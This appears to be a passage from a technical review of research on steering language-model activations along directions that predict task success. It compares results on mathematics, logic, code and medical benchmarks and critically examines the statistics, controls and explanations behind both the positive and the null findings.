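| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 85.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 72.7 | 79.8 |

COMPASS beat the unsteered model in all nine cases, by 2.8 to 38.6 points. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 16 points on GSM8K, but the three GSM8K gains are 16.9, 13.6 and 38.6 points, which average 23.0. Leaving out Gemma4-12B does not explain the discrepancy, because the average would then be about 15.

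Steering raises some models' accuracy to about the level they reach with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its working. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B solved 83.7 percent of the problems with steering and 83.4 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower with steering, at 89.8 percent against 92.3, and Gemma4-12B scored much lower, at 88.0 percent against 96.1. Steered answers were longer than unsteered ones but shorter than chain-of-thought answers. On SVAMP, Llama-3.1-8B used an average of 48 tokens unsteered, 81 steered and 157 with the chain-of-thought prompt.

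COMPASS beat Fractional Reasoning in seven of nine comparisons, tied one and lost one (Gemma4-12B on SVAMP). Several of the wins were by less than five points, and Fractional Reasoning had an advantage because Dutta and colleagues report its best result over a range of strengths, whereas they fixed the strength of COMPASS before testing. The two methods get their directions from very different data. Fractional Reasoning contrasts two prompts, one of which asks for a chain of thought, while COMPASS needs only a record of which direct answers were right. The methods still often reach similar accuracy, which suggests that they may change the model in much the same way.

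The comparison with ITI is less informative. ITI did worse than no steering in eight of the nine cases, even though Dutta and colleagues again report its best result over a range of α. But their range started at 8, and a small enough push would have left accuracy roughly unchanged. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) tried weaker pushes with ITI on the same model and benchmark, steering 24 to 96 heads. At an α of 0.5, accuracy was as high as 49.8 percent, compared with 47.8 percent unsteered. At an α of 5, it fell to between 21 and 31 percent. So ITI's poor results in the table may be due more to the strength of the push than to the choice of heads.

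### Transfer and controls

If the direction captured only a quirk of its training problems, steering along it should not help on other problems. Dutta and colleagues applied the heads, directions and strengths they had chosen on GSM8K to GSM-Plus, which has 9,233 usable problems made by altering GSM8K's test problems. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 60.4 to 71.1 percent and Qwen3-4B from 65.6 to 80.4 percent. They also applied the settings from MATH to HARP, a set of 4,780 problems from American mathematics competitions. Qwen3-4B improved from 35.4 to 49.1 percent, but Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 21.5 to 22.7 percent and wrote about twice as many tokens.

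These tests measure transfer between sets of short-answer mathematics problems, all using the same kind of direct-answer prompt. They do not show whether a direction found on mathematics problems would help with trivia or code.

The controls address a different worry, that any push of this size would have had the same effect. On MATH-500, Dutta and colleagues compared three ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 40.8 percent of the problems without steering in this experiment:

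- With the selected heads and the success direction, it solved 45.0 percent.
- With eight random heads from the same layers and the success direction, it solved 41.1 percent.
- With the selected heads and a random direction of equal size, it solved 39.7 percent.

Both the direction and the heads seem to matter, but the experiment is weak. The whole gain is 4.2 points, or 21 problems out of 500, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 also shows the smallest of the nine gains in the main results. The same controls on GSM8K, where steering added 17 points, would have been more convincing. Cho and colleagues did find a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, where only the learned direction, not random ones, had a significant effect.

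Reversing the push gives stronger evidence. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B solved 65.0 percent of the problems unsteered, 82.9 percent with a push toward success and 46.8 percent with an equal push toward failure. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B went from 53.8 percent unsteered to 77.6 percent with the push toward success and 28.0 percent with the push toward failure. A drop in accuracy would not mean much by itself, since a push of 15 or 25 standard deviations could easily damage a model. But the two pushes are the same size and act on the same heads, so size alone can't explain a difference of 36 or 50 points between them. The sign of the direction also affects accuracy, as this view predicts.

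Dutta and colleagues also varied the number of steered heads. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B solved 83.7 percent of the problems with eight heads steered, 81.9 with four, 80.4 with two and 75.1 with one. Steering a single head accounts for about half of the gain.

The unsteered accuracies in these experiments are 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than in the main table, possibly because of a difference in grading. Dutta and colleagues first grade each response with fixed rules. They then have the unsteered model restate the final answer of every response marked wrong, and grade it again. This second pass can raise the measured accuracy but not lower it, so the numbers would be slightly lower if the experiments with controls used only the first pass. The differences are small next to the gains on GSM8K.

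The random-head result may also explain why other researchers get null results. Pushing random heads along the success direction did almost nothing, even though the direction in those heads came from the same comparison of successes and failures. Researchers who steered the residual stream and found no effect, such as Sanyal and colleagues, may therefore only have pushed in the wrong place. This explanation could be used to excuse every failure, but it is testable because the score predicts in advance which heads should work, and other researchers can check those predictions on new models and tasks.

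### Correcting a model while it works

COMPASS applies the same push whether or not the model is about to make a mistake. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues argue that this suits reasoning poorly, because a model can take many correct steps before a wrong one. Their method monitors a few attention heads and intervenes only when the activations start to look like those of a failed attempt.

To fit it, they sample up to eight solutions to each problem and keep the problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution. For each problem and each head, they compute the difference between the average activations over the correct and incorrect solutions. Both averages come from the same problem, so its topic and difficulty mostly cancel out, unlike in COMPASS. They then find the few directions along which these differences vary most across problems, and call the span of those directions the error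 subspace.

While the model writes, the method measures how far each monitored head has moved into the error subspace from the average activation on correct solutions, μ₊. If the distance exceeds a threshold, which they set from the distances that occur in correct solutions, the method replaces the activation a with

a′ = a − αBᵀB(a − μ₊)

The rows of the matrix B are the error directions, so BᵀB(a − μ₊) is the part of the deviation that lies in the error subspace. When α is 1, the correction removes that part and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a head's deviation from the average is (3, 1) and the only error direction is (1, 0), the deviation becomes (0, 1).

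They tested the method on mathematics and on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without and with steering.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.8 → 53.0 | 61.4 → 64.8 |
| GSM8K | 86.0 → 86.7 | 89.9 → 91.3 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 → 60.4 | 56.0 → 60.4 |
| MBPP | 56.2 → 57.4 | 58.7 → 60.4 |

All eight changes are improvements, which would be unlikely if steering had no effect and the researchers had fixed every setting in advance. But no single improvement is well established. For Gemma-4-E4B on MATH-500, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at 57.2 to 65.6 without steering and 60.6 to 69.0 with it. The 53.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B is also the highest result among six settings compared on the same 500 problems. Four of the other settings gave between 49.2 and 50.2 percent, only about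 2 points above the unsteered model.

The GSM8K results help in interpreting those of COMPASS. Unsteered Llama-3.1-8B solved 86.0 percent of the problems here, and steering added less than a point. The unsteered score is about 19 points higher than under the direct-answer prompt of Dutta and colleagues. Steering helps most on this benchmark when the prompt discourages the model from writing out its working.

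Sun and colleagues have a related method for Llama-3.1-8B. They use correct solutions to work out an ideal path through activation space, and nudge the model back when it strays too far from it. They describe the accuracy gains from steering only when they predict a failure as modest but consistent.

An experiment on code shows why selective steering might matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for success directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Constant steering along these directions fixed 4.04 percent of cases and corrupted 14.66 percent. The paper recommends steering only when a separate direction predicts an error. That might prevent much of the corruption, but it could not increase the small number of fixes.

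Selective steering also cannot help if no useful direction exists. Nwadike and colleagues optimised a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely in their model with 3 million parameters, but this did not consistently improve the model's reasoning. It is unclear how far this result applies to models a thousand times larger. Their model learned a single arithmetic game from scratch and always writes out its search, so it lacks a more careful way of working that steering could elicit.

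### Steering toward "easier"

A model's success depends partly on how hard the problem is, so a difficulty direction should be closely related to a success direction. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for a difficulty direction in 60 models by training linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt to predict numerical difficulty ratings. The ratings for AMC competition problems and Codeforces programming problems come from human results, while those for GSM8K come from the results of many language models.

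The probes predicted human difficulty ratings much better than ratings of difficulty for language models. The best rank correlations were 0.88 for AMC and 0.81 for Codeforces, both with human ratings, compared with 0.58 for GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans more clearly than difficulty for language models. However, the two kinds of rating cover different problems. GSM8K contains only grade-school problems, which probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems, and a narrower range would lower the correlation for either kind of rating.

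They also tracked the probes while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.7 to 76.2 percent. After they removed the overall trend over training, versions of the model whose activations better predicted human difficulty ratings also tended to solve more problems. For model-derived ratings, the relationship was slightly negative. These results come from one training run, and the correlation does not establish that a clearer representation of difficulty made the model better.

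Steering is a more direct test. Lugoloobi and Russell pushed the same model, before this training, along the weights of the AMC probe, with strengths from −3 to 3, where negative values mean "easier". On MATH-500, pushing toward "easier" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, and the strongest push worked particularly well. Pushing toward "harder" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, although a push of strength 1 raised it on the hard ones. They report the accuracies only in a graph.

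This fits the view that steering improves performance, even though the direction did not come from the model's own successes and failures. But their example suggests a less interesting explanation, that steering may just have stopped the model from repeating itself. The problem gives the sum of some positive numbers as 96, the sum of their squares as 144 and the sum of their cubes as 216, and asks how many numbers there are. Since 144² = 96 × 216, the numbers must all equal 1.5, so there are 64 of them. The unsteered model failed because it repeated a single fragment of a word until it ran out of space, not because it got the mathematics wrong. With a push of −3, it wrote some Python code and gave the answer 64.

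Lugoloobi and Russell report that steering toward "easier" generally produced shorter responses with more code. Some of the gain may therefore come from stopping runaway repetition, which steering in many other directions might also do. They do not report a comparison with random directions. They also tested steering on only this model, so they caution that the effect may be specific to it.

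## The view that task performance does not depend on the signal

A direction can predict a model's success even if steering along it does not improve performance. In the clearest case, Sanyal and colleagues report that steering did not change accuracy on mathematics, logic, coding and planning problems. They conclude that the signal reflects the model's work without affecting it.

In three later studies of quite different models, researchers could also predict success but could not improve it by steering. In one of these studies, however, steering toward failure greatly reduced performance, which is some evidence against the claim that performance does not depend on the signal.

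### A changed reading and unchanged answers

Sanyal and colleagues studied Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. They matched their 846 mathematics problems for topic and length, and removed true-or-false questions and other formats that a probe could recognise without any information about difficulty. The solved problems averaged 83.2 tokens and the unsolved ones 83.1.

The linear probes' accuracy peaked at 70 to 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose as the model read the problem, from 54 percent a tenth of the way through the prompt to 65 percent halfway through and 74 percent at the last token. Three kinds of non-linear classifier did no better than 75 percent, so the linear probes seem to capture nearly everything that these classifiers can find.

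Sanyal and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the residual stream at the last prompt token, in the layer where the probe was most accurate. They first steered toward success on held-out problems that the probe predicted the model would fail, then toward failure on problems that the model solved. The table shows the probe's average prediction of success and the model's accuracy before and after steering in each direction.

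| Task | Probe, pushed toward success | Accuracy (%) | Probe, pushed toward failure | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4 → 8.4 | 0.94 → 0.05 | 91.3 → 91.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.11 → 0.95 | 12.6 → 12.8 | 0.91 → 0.08 | 89.5 → 89.7 |
| Coding | 0.08 → 0.96 | 10.9 → 10.8 | 0.95 → 0.06 | 93.1 → 93.0 |
| Planning | 0.15 → 0.94 | 13.1 → 13.1 | 0.89 → 0.11 | 90.4 → 90.4 |

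A null result from steering toward failure is stronger evidence for this view than one from steering toward success. If steering toward success doesn't help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, the problems may just be too hard for it. Difficulty can't explain the result if a model that solves 90 percent of a set still solves 90 percent when steering makes the probe predict failure.

But the results look more uniform than chance would produce. No accuracy moved by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the eight p-values all lie between 0.91 and 0.99. If steering had no effect and the tests were independent and properly set up, the p-values would be spread between 0 and 1, and the chance of all eight exceeding 0.91 would be less than one in a hundred million. One innocent explanation is that the tests treated the steered and unsteered runs as separate samples, although both used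 the same problems. Such a test gives p-values near 1 when steering changes almost none of the answers.

If that is what happened, the push hardly changed the answers, rather than fixing some and spoiling others. A push too weak or too badly placed to affect the rest of the computation would have this effect. This is hard to check because Sanyal and colleagues do not give the strength α or the number of test problems. They also report no comparison with a random direction, and give one result per task without saying which of the three models it comes from.

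### What the probe's reading can show

It may seem that a weak push could not have moved the probe from 0.04 to 0.97. In fact it easily could. The probe computes w·h + b and converts this score into a probability. When the experimenter adds αw to the activation, the score becomes

w·(h + αw) + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This sum is always positive, so any positive α raises the score, whatever the model then does with the altered activation. A probability of 0.04 corresponds to a score of about −3.2, and 0.97 to a score of about 3.5. The experimenter only has to pick an α that makes α‖w‖² equal to 6.7.

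A small change to the activation can completely flip the probe's output. Suppose that w has length 2 and a typical activation has length 100 (both numbers are invented). The push then has length α‖w‖ = 6.7 ÷ 2, or about 3.3, which is about 3 percent of the activation's length.

The flipped reading confirms that the researchers added the vector they meant to add, but not that later layers represented a changed forecast. To test that, they would have to look for the change somewhere they had not added it. A probe on a later layer at the same token might just detect what remains of the added vector in the residual stream. A probe on the first few tokens of the answer would be better, because information about the vector could get there only if attention heads copied it. They could also ask the steered model how confident it is. Sanyal and colleagues report none of these checks.

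One possible reply is that *Confidence is Not Competence* defines a "solvability belief" as a linearly decodable state that predicts success. If that belief is whatever the probe reads, then changing the reading changes the belief. But on this definition the result is less surprising than the title suggests. It shows that a vector can change a probe's output without changing the model's answers, but not that the model has become confident without performing better.

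### Whether dimensionality explains the null result

Sanyal and colleagues explain their result by the number of dimensions that the activations occupy. They measure it with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th principal component. The principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. If activations vary equally along ten directions and not at all along any others, the ratio is 10. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36 ÷ 18 = 2, which is less than 3 because most of the variance is along one direction.

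At the end of the prompt, the ratio was 33.6 for activations on the "solved" side and 44.4 on the "unsolved" side. While the models wrote out their working, it was 16.0 for successful attempts and 17.9 for failed ones. Sanyal and colleagues describe this as two systems, one that assesses the problem in a high-dimensional space and one that carries out the solution in a space with far fewer dimensions. On their account, a small push in the high-dimensional space cannot change which narrow path the model then follows.

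The figures do not establish this. The participation ratio describes how activations vary across examples, whereas steering depends on how later layers respond to a change. A model could be very sensitive to a direction along which its activations rarely vary, or insensitive to one along which they vary a lot. The gap is also modest, at roughly two to three times, although one of the paper's captions describes it as an order of magnitude. Some of the gap may come from the choice of activations. Those at the end of the prompt all come from the same position, while those from the working may differ mainly in what kind of token the model is writing. A few strong patterns of that sort would lower the ratio.

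The paper's other evidence is a sharp switch at the first token of the working. Sanyal and colleagues fitted one set of principal components to activations from the end of the prompt and another to activations from the working. They then measured how much of each activation lay within each set as a model worked through a problem. The first set fitted well until the working began, and the second immediately fitted better from then on. But each set should best fit the kind of activation it came from, so some switch would be expected even if the two phases were closely connected.

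The explanation also rules out too much. Nwadike and colleagues cite work in which a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. A model that refuses must also go from reading a prompt to writing a reply, so if a drop in dimensions stopped a push from having any effect, it should stop a push along the refusal direction too.

A more direct test gave no support to a related explanation, that steering fails because the changes an experimenter can make lie outside the directions that matter for success. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran the test on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The direction separating correct from incorrect continuations had 1.8 percent of its squared length within the span of the changes Kirin had made, compared with an expected 1.4 percent for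 a random direction and 2.3 percent for directions fitted to shuffled labels. The test is weak because only 8 of the 344 continuations were correct.

### Searching for a direction that works

A null result with one direction does not rule out that another would have worked. Nwadike and colleagues designed their 3-million-parameter model to make it practical to test many directions. In the model's task, ChainSearch, the player gets six numbers and tries to reach a target between 100 and 999 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them, using each number at most once.

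One of the solutions used in training is for the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425. It starts with 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450. It then backtracks to the original six numbers, marking this step with the word BACK. Next come 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425, followed by the word SUCCESS and the answer, (10 × 50) − 75.

Nwadike and colleagues label each step twice, by whether the target can still be reached and by whether the final expression is correct. The second label is positive at every step of this attempt, even the multiplication that isn't used in the solution.

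A linear probe predicted the final answer's correctness better than chance early in an attempt, and its AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The late predictions are of limited use for steering because by then the model has usually either found the target or missed it.

Without steering, the model gave a correct expression for 71.1 percent of 9,000 test problems. At that rate it would get about 74 of 256 problems wrong, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Nearly 4 percent of its operations are invalid, and an attempt usually contains several operations, so some of the improvement may come from more reliable arithmetic rather than better searching.

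Nwadike and colleagues tried three kinds of direction:

- the weights of a linear probe
- the difference of means
- a vector v that they optimised directly, by keeping the model's parameters fixed and adjusting v until adding it made the tokens of a correct final answer as probable as possible

The optimised vector is the most interesting of the three because it doesn't depend on a probe. If steering fails only because the direction that best predicts success is not the one that produces it, optimisation might find the one that does.

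Steering Language Models Along Directions That Predict Task Success reports that steering attention heads corrected at most 5 of 256 answers in any setting. The difference of means corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones, and the optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. The probe's weights, applied to 22 heads at once, corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Reversing the difference of means had no consistent effect either, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one end of the direction represents better reasoning.

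They also steered the residual stream and the MLP outputs, and pushed at various points in an attempt, either once or before every calculation. More frequent pushes changed more answers, mostly for the worse. In all, they tested 236 settings on 256 or 512 problems each. They had planned to run promising settings on up to 16,114 problems, but none did well enough. The pushes changed how long the attempts were and how often the model backtracked, but did not make it search better.

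This search is much more thorough than that of Sanyal and colleagues, but in the sweep they show, Nwadike and colleagues tried each strength on only 16 validation problems. The unsteered model would get about five of those wrong, so a strength could easily have looked best by chance.

The other weak point is that they optimised the vector to make the correct expression likely after whatever working the model had already written. When that working is a failed search, the correct expression may have little to do with it. A single fixed vector also can't supply the expression, which is different for every problem, so it could help only by improving the working in some general way, which the optimisation did not directly reward.

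Kirin ran a similar search on Ouro-RLTT, where the signal appears before the model states an answer. Kirin had the model solve synthetic logic problems, took the first 48 tokens of each response, and kept only the responses that had not stated an answer by that point. A probe on the activations predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens.

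Much of the probe's ability to predict success may reflect how hard the problem is. On a second set of problems, the probe scored 0.683, and token confidence combined with simple facts about the problem, such as its length, scored 0.681. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong response to the same problem, which holds difficulty constant, the probe scored the right one higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs.

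For steering, Kirin tried seven ways of choosing the direction. Four came straight from activations or probes:

- the probe's weights
- a rescaled version of those weights
- the difference of means
- the gradient of a probe's score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest from a given activation

The other three were adapters, which are small trained modules. Kirin derived one from a classifier, trained another to make the correct answer more likely, and trained the third by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses for being right.

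None of the seven produced a consistent change in success on new problems. The clearest case is the adapter trained by reinforcement learning, which earned more reward during training but did no better on 12 held-out tasks than a random direction of the same size. Twelve tasks are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The steering directions also came from older probes rather than the one that reads the first 48 tokens, so Kirin did not steer along the direction with the best evidence.

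Kirin offers several possible reasons for the failure. The model's repeated passes may distort the steering, the strengths that were safe to use may have been too small, and nothing in the model's training linked these directions to success. Kirin tried to create this link by training an adapter so that adding a fixed direction went with correct answers and subtracting it went with incorrect ones. On 90 held-out problems, adding the direction then changed accuracy by 0.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from −3.6 to 5.0. With a second adapter, trained with the signs shuffled, the change was −1.1 points. Both adapters lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by more than 7 points, which outweighed any gain from adding the direction.

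The same model's activations were useful for deciding which finished answers to trust. Kirin applied a probe to the reasoning up to the final-answer line and accepted the 70 percent of answers with the highest scores. Of these, 92.6 percent were correct, compared with 88.4 percent when Kirin ranked answers by length and token confidence alone.

### Code and the push toward failure

In all these experiments, a model can't take back a wrong token and can at best write a correction afterwards. Diffusion language models instead start from a sequence of masked positions and fill it in over many rounds, called denoising steps, so a signal about correctness could appear while much of the program can still change. This makes them a promising place to look for a direction that improves performance.

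Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, had six code-writing diffusion models attempt programming problems several times each. They ran the attempts against unit tests and kept the problems with both passing and failing attempts. They then took the difference of means and measured how often it ranked a passing attempt above a failing one for the same problem. The best layer's AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the models.

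To check whether the direction tracked more than style, researchers made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared changed programs that still passed with ones that failed. For DiffuCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, the direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.69 on another, so the signal is present even when programs look nearly identical. But it may not add much to what the output probabilities already show. On 19 problems, the probe scored 0.842 for DiffuCoder, and a measure of the model's confidence in its tokens scored 0.838.

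They steered only DiffuCoder. In a first experiment, the model's programs passed the tests 43.3 percent of the time without steering and 42.9 percent of the time with steering in a random direction, averaged over ten directions. Steering toward the passing programs lowered the pass rate to 38.8 percent, and steering toward the failing ones lowered it to 29.8 percent.

In a second experiment, on 30 tasks, they steered one layer at every denoising step, using a vector 40 percent as long as a typical activation. They also optimised a direction to make the tokens of correct programs more probable. The table shows how many of the 30 programs passed the tests and how many compiled, meaning the code was valid enough to run.

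| Push | Passed | Compiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Toward passing, all positions | 14 | 24 |
| Toward failing, all positions | 5 | 16 |
| Toward passing, masked positions only | 15 | 25 |
| Toward failing, masked positions only | 10 | 21 |
| Random, all positions | 15 | 22 |
| Random reversed, all positions | 14 | 24 |
| Random, masked positions only | 16 | 25 |
| Optimised, all positions | 5 | 9 |
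| Optimised reversed, all positions | 15 | 27 |
| Optimised, masked positions only | 7 | 12 |

Steering toward passing never helped, which agrees with the other null results. The poor result of the optimised direction is only weak evidence that no good direction exists. Miglani and colleagues fitted it to just eight correct programs in 25 steps, and a direction fitted to so few examples may well be a bad one.

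Surprisingly, the push toward failure cut the number of passing programs from 15 to 5. Random pushes of the same size did almost nothing, so size alone cannot explain the damage. The push toward failure also did more than break the syntax, because the pass rate among programs that compiled fell from 15 of 26 without steering to 5 of 16. With the two random pushes at all positions, 15 of 22 and 14 of 24 compiled programs passed.

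These numbers are small, but they are evidence against the claim that performance doesn't depend on the signal. Something along this direction matters to how DiffuCoder writes code, even though having more of it does not help. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that reversing their push seriously harmed performance on mathematics, in a setting where pushing toward success helped. The exception is Sanyal and colleagues, whose push toward failure left accuracy unchanged at about 90 percent on all four tasks.

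Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict of "correct" is too coarse to repair a program. One failing program may need a different loop condition, another a missing update, and a third a different algorithm. All three are labeled "fail", but no single vector contains all three repairs. Likewise, each ChainSearch puzzle needs its own expression. This seems to explain the null results better than dimensionality does, because it also suggests that steering could work where many failures have the same cause and remedy.

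This view doesn't fully explain the damage, though. Miglani and colleagues point out that a push can break working code without supplying what broken code needs, but if that were the whole explanation, random pushes should break working code too. Perhaps the direction reflects something that most working programs have in common, such as coherence or completeness. Losing it could make a program fail, but adding more wouldn't help a program that already has it. Miglani and colleagues did not test this.

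They also added random noise to DiffuCoder's activations. The probe's AUROC fell, while the share of programs that passed stayed fairly stable. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that performance does not depend on the signal, because AUROC can fall even if the noise leaves the relevant information within each program intact. In the probe measurements, each program got its own random noise, which shifted its score by a different amount and scrambled the ranking between programs. The AUROC and pass-rate curves also cover different ranges of noise, so they are difficult to compare directly.

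### Wrong heads or wrong strengths

Someone who thinks steering improves performance can reply that these researchers steered in the wrong place or by the wrong amount. Dutta and colleagues' random-head result gives this reply some support.

The reply is strongest against Sanyal and colleagues. They steered at one token in one layer, and chose that layer because the probe was most accurate there. They argue that steering has the most leverage at this point, but a layer where a signal is easy to read need not be one where it affects what the model writes. Their choice of direction may also have weakened the effect. When Inference-Time Intervention steered LLaMA-7B toward truthful answers, using the probe's weights helped much less than using the difference of means. The strength of Sanyal and colleagues' steering is unknown, and almost nothing changed in their eight comparisons, so it is quite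 possible that they never really tested whether the signal affects performance.

Kirin comes close to accepting this reply, since it lists weak pushes among the possible causes of its null results and says that those results hold only for the methods and strengths tested.

This objection is weaker against Nwadike and colleagues. They varied the component, the position, the number of heads and the sign, and they compared heads chosen for separating correct from incorrect attempts with heads chosen at random. Neither set of heads helped consistently. Their optimised vector also answers part of the objection, because they fitted it to the model's output rather than to a probe's score. The objection still applies to their choice of strengths, which they based on a small sample.

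The DiffuCoder results limit the reply in a different way, because the push cut that model's number of passing programs by two thirds. Changing activations at that layer clearly affects performance, so the layer was not simply the wrong place to push. The push may instead have been too strong. At 40 percent of an activation's length, it could have carried the model past any useful point, and a gentler push toward passing might have done better. The experiment tested only one strength on 30 tasks and could not have detected a gain of a few percentage points.

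None of the four studies chose attention heads by their estimated effect on the model's output, a step Dutta and colleagues consider essential. They tested it only on mathematics, so it is not yet known whether it would make steering work on logic puzzles, planning or code.

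## The view that the signal cannot be separated from the task computation

Steering DiffuCoder toward failure made it write far fewer working programs, but steering it toward success did not help. One explanation is that the model uses the success direction, but the same direction is also part of the computation that performs the task. Steering meant to change only the model's forecast of success then also disturbs that computation. Liu argues for this view and calls the overlap "entanglement."

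If this view is right, steering toward success should improve performance little, as Sanyal and colleagues found. But removing the direction should make the model perform worse, which should not happen if performance doesn't depend on the signal.

### Questions the model usually gets right

Liu's medical questions come from MedQA, a multiple-choice set. Llama-3.1-8B attempted each question ten times, writing out its reasoning each time. Liu focuses on the wrong attempts at questions that the model got right at least six times out of ten, since the model can evidently find those answers. Liu calls these failures "overthinking", which is misleading because length plays almost no part in the definition. An attempt must be longer than 200 tokens to count, but over 99 percent of all wrong attempts are that long.

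Liu recorded the activation at the last token of each finished attempt and trained several probes, including one to distinguish overthinking from other failures, such as factual errors. This probe is 71.6 percent accurate, but a probe that never predicted overthinking would score 66.7 percent, because two thirds of the failures in the data are of other kinds. The abstract calls the 71.6 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two groups. The body of the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3 percent, where guessing would give 50. The probe correctly classifies 90 percent of the other failures but only 34 percent of the overthinking ones.

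A second probe separates overthinking from correct attempts at the same questions and reaches 81.5 percent. It is the stronger of the two probes and more closely resembles the success probes in other studies.

Liu argues that the overthinking signal arises while the model writes, because a probe at the end of the prompt reaches only 54.4 percent balanced accuracy. Liu compares this with 71.6 percent, but the corresponding balanced accuracy is 62.3 percent, so the gap is about 8 points rather than 17.

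### Pushes that change answers without improving them

Liu computed a difference-of-means direction from each kind of failure to the correct attempts, and averaged these to get a shared direction. Liu tested 29 configurations on Llama-3.1-8B, most of them on all 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, the layers and the strength. At an α of 1.5, the added vector is about 17 percent as long as a typical activation. The table shows some of the results.

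| Direction | α | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all failures | 1.5 | −12.1 | 28.2 | 33.7 |
| Matched to the detected kind of failure | 1.5 | −0.2 | 32.0 | 17.4 |
| Matched to the detected kind of failure | 3.0 | +0.2 | 31.1 | 16.4 |
| Matched, at five layers | 1.5 | −1.6 | 35.5 | 22.2 |
| Matched, from the end of the prompt | 1.5 | +1.6 | 34.7 | 16.4 |
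| Weights of the 81.5 percent probe | 1.5 | +1.5 | 36.0 | 15.8 |
| Weights of the 81.5 percent probe | 3.0 | −3.8 | 33.7 | 22.4 |

These pushes were strong enough to have an effect. In the second row, the model changed about 142 answers from wrong to right and about 144 from right to wrong, so the changes nearly cancelled out, as Nwadike and colleagues also found in their arithmetic game. Some answers would have changed without steering, because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. Unsteered accuracy in the steering experiments varied from 64.0 to 67.4 percent between runs, and Liu does not say how many answers differ between two unsteered runs.

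None of the 29 configurations significantly raised accuracy and seven significantly lowered it, although the abstract reports an effect of about zero for all 29. Small gains remain possible. In the second row of the table, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points.

The probe also did not predict which questions steering would help. The correlation between its confidence on a question and the effect of steering was −0.002.

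The difference in temperature between collecting the failures and steering is unlikely to have hidden a gain. Liu collected the failures at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, and steered at a low one. At the low temperature, the model answers most of the overthinking questions correctly, which leaves fewer of these failures to fix. But when Liu steered at the original temperature on 300 questions, accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

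### The specificity ratio

Liu's geometric evidence for entanglement is the specificity ratio, which measures how much of a direction is not shared with the others:

specificity = ‖v − p‖² / ‖v‖²

Here v is the direction for one kind of failure, and p is the part of v that lies along the shared direction. Suppose the three failure directions are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average points along (1, 0). For (0.8, 0.6), the part left over, v − p, is (0, 0.6), so the ratio is 0.36. For (1, 0), nothing is left over, so the ratio is 0.

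The ratio for overthinking is 0.119, so 88 percent of the overthinking direction's squared length lies along the shared direction. The shared direction is the average difference between correct and incorrect attempts, which makes it an ordinary success direction. A low ratio therefore shows that several kinds of failure differ from correct attempts in much the same way. The formula does not measure computation, although Liu describes the result as overlap with the computation that does the task.

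Some of this similarity is built in, because Liu measures every failure direction as a difference from correct attempts. As a check, Liu computed the difference between overthinking and factual errors, which involves no correct attempts. It still had a cosine of 0.86 with the success direction (1 would mean the same direction). This is better evidence that the two signals overlap, but the reason may simply be that a failed attempt at a question the model usually gets right resembles a correct attempt more than a factual error does.

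The result of another check is harder to explain. When Liu shuffled the labels of the failed attempts, the average ratio rose to 0.370. It should have been close to zero, because shuffled groups should have almost identical averages, and so almost identical directions.

For comparison, Liu computed the ratio for a refusal direction and got 0.999. Steering along this direction had a modest effect. The model refused 4 of 50 borderline requests without steering and up to 9 when pushed toward refusal, but pushing it toward compliance made no difference. Liu suggests that the ratio might predict which directions can steer a model, but describes this as a hypothesis from a two-point comparison.

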